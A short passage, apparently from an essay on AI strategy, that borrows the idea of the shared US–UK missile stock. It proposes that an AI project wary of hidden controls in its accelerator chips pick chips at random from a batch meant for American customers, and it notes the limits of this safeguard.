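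The shared missile stock offers another protection that would work for an AI project. If nobody knows in advance which missiles a British submarine will receive, it is hard to tamper with Britain's missiles without risking America's own. A project worried about hidden controls in its accelerators could ask to pick the chips at random from a large batch meant for American customers. This would cost very little and make it hard to sell the project specially altered chips. It would not reveal a control that the maker had put in every chip, or help if the maker stopped selling to the project.
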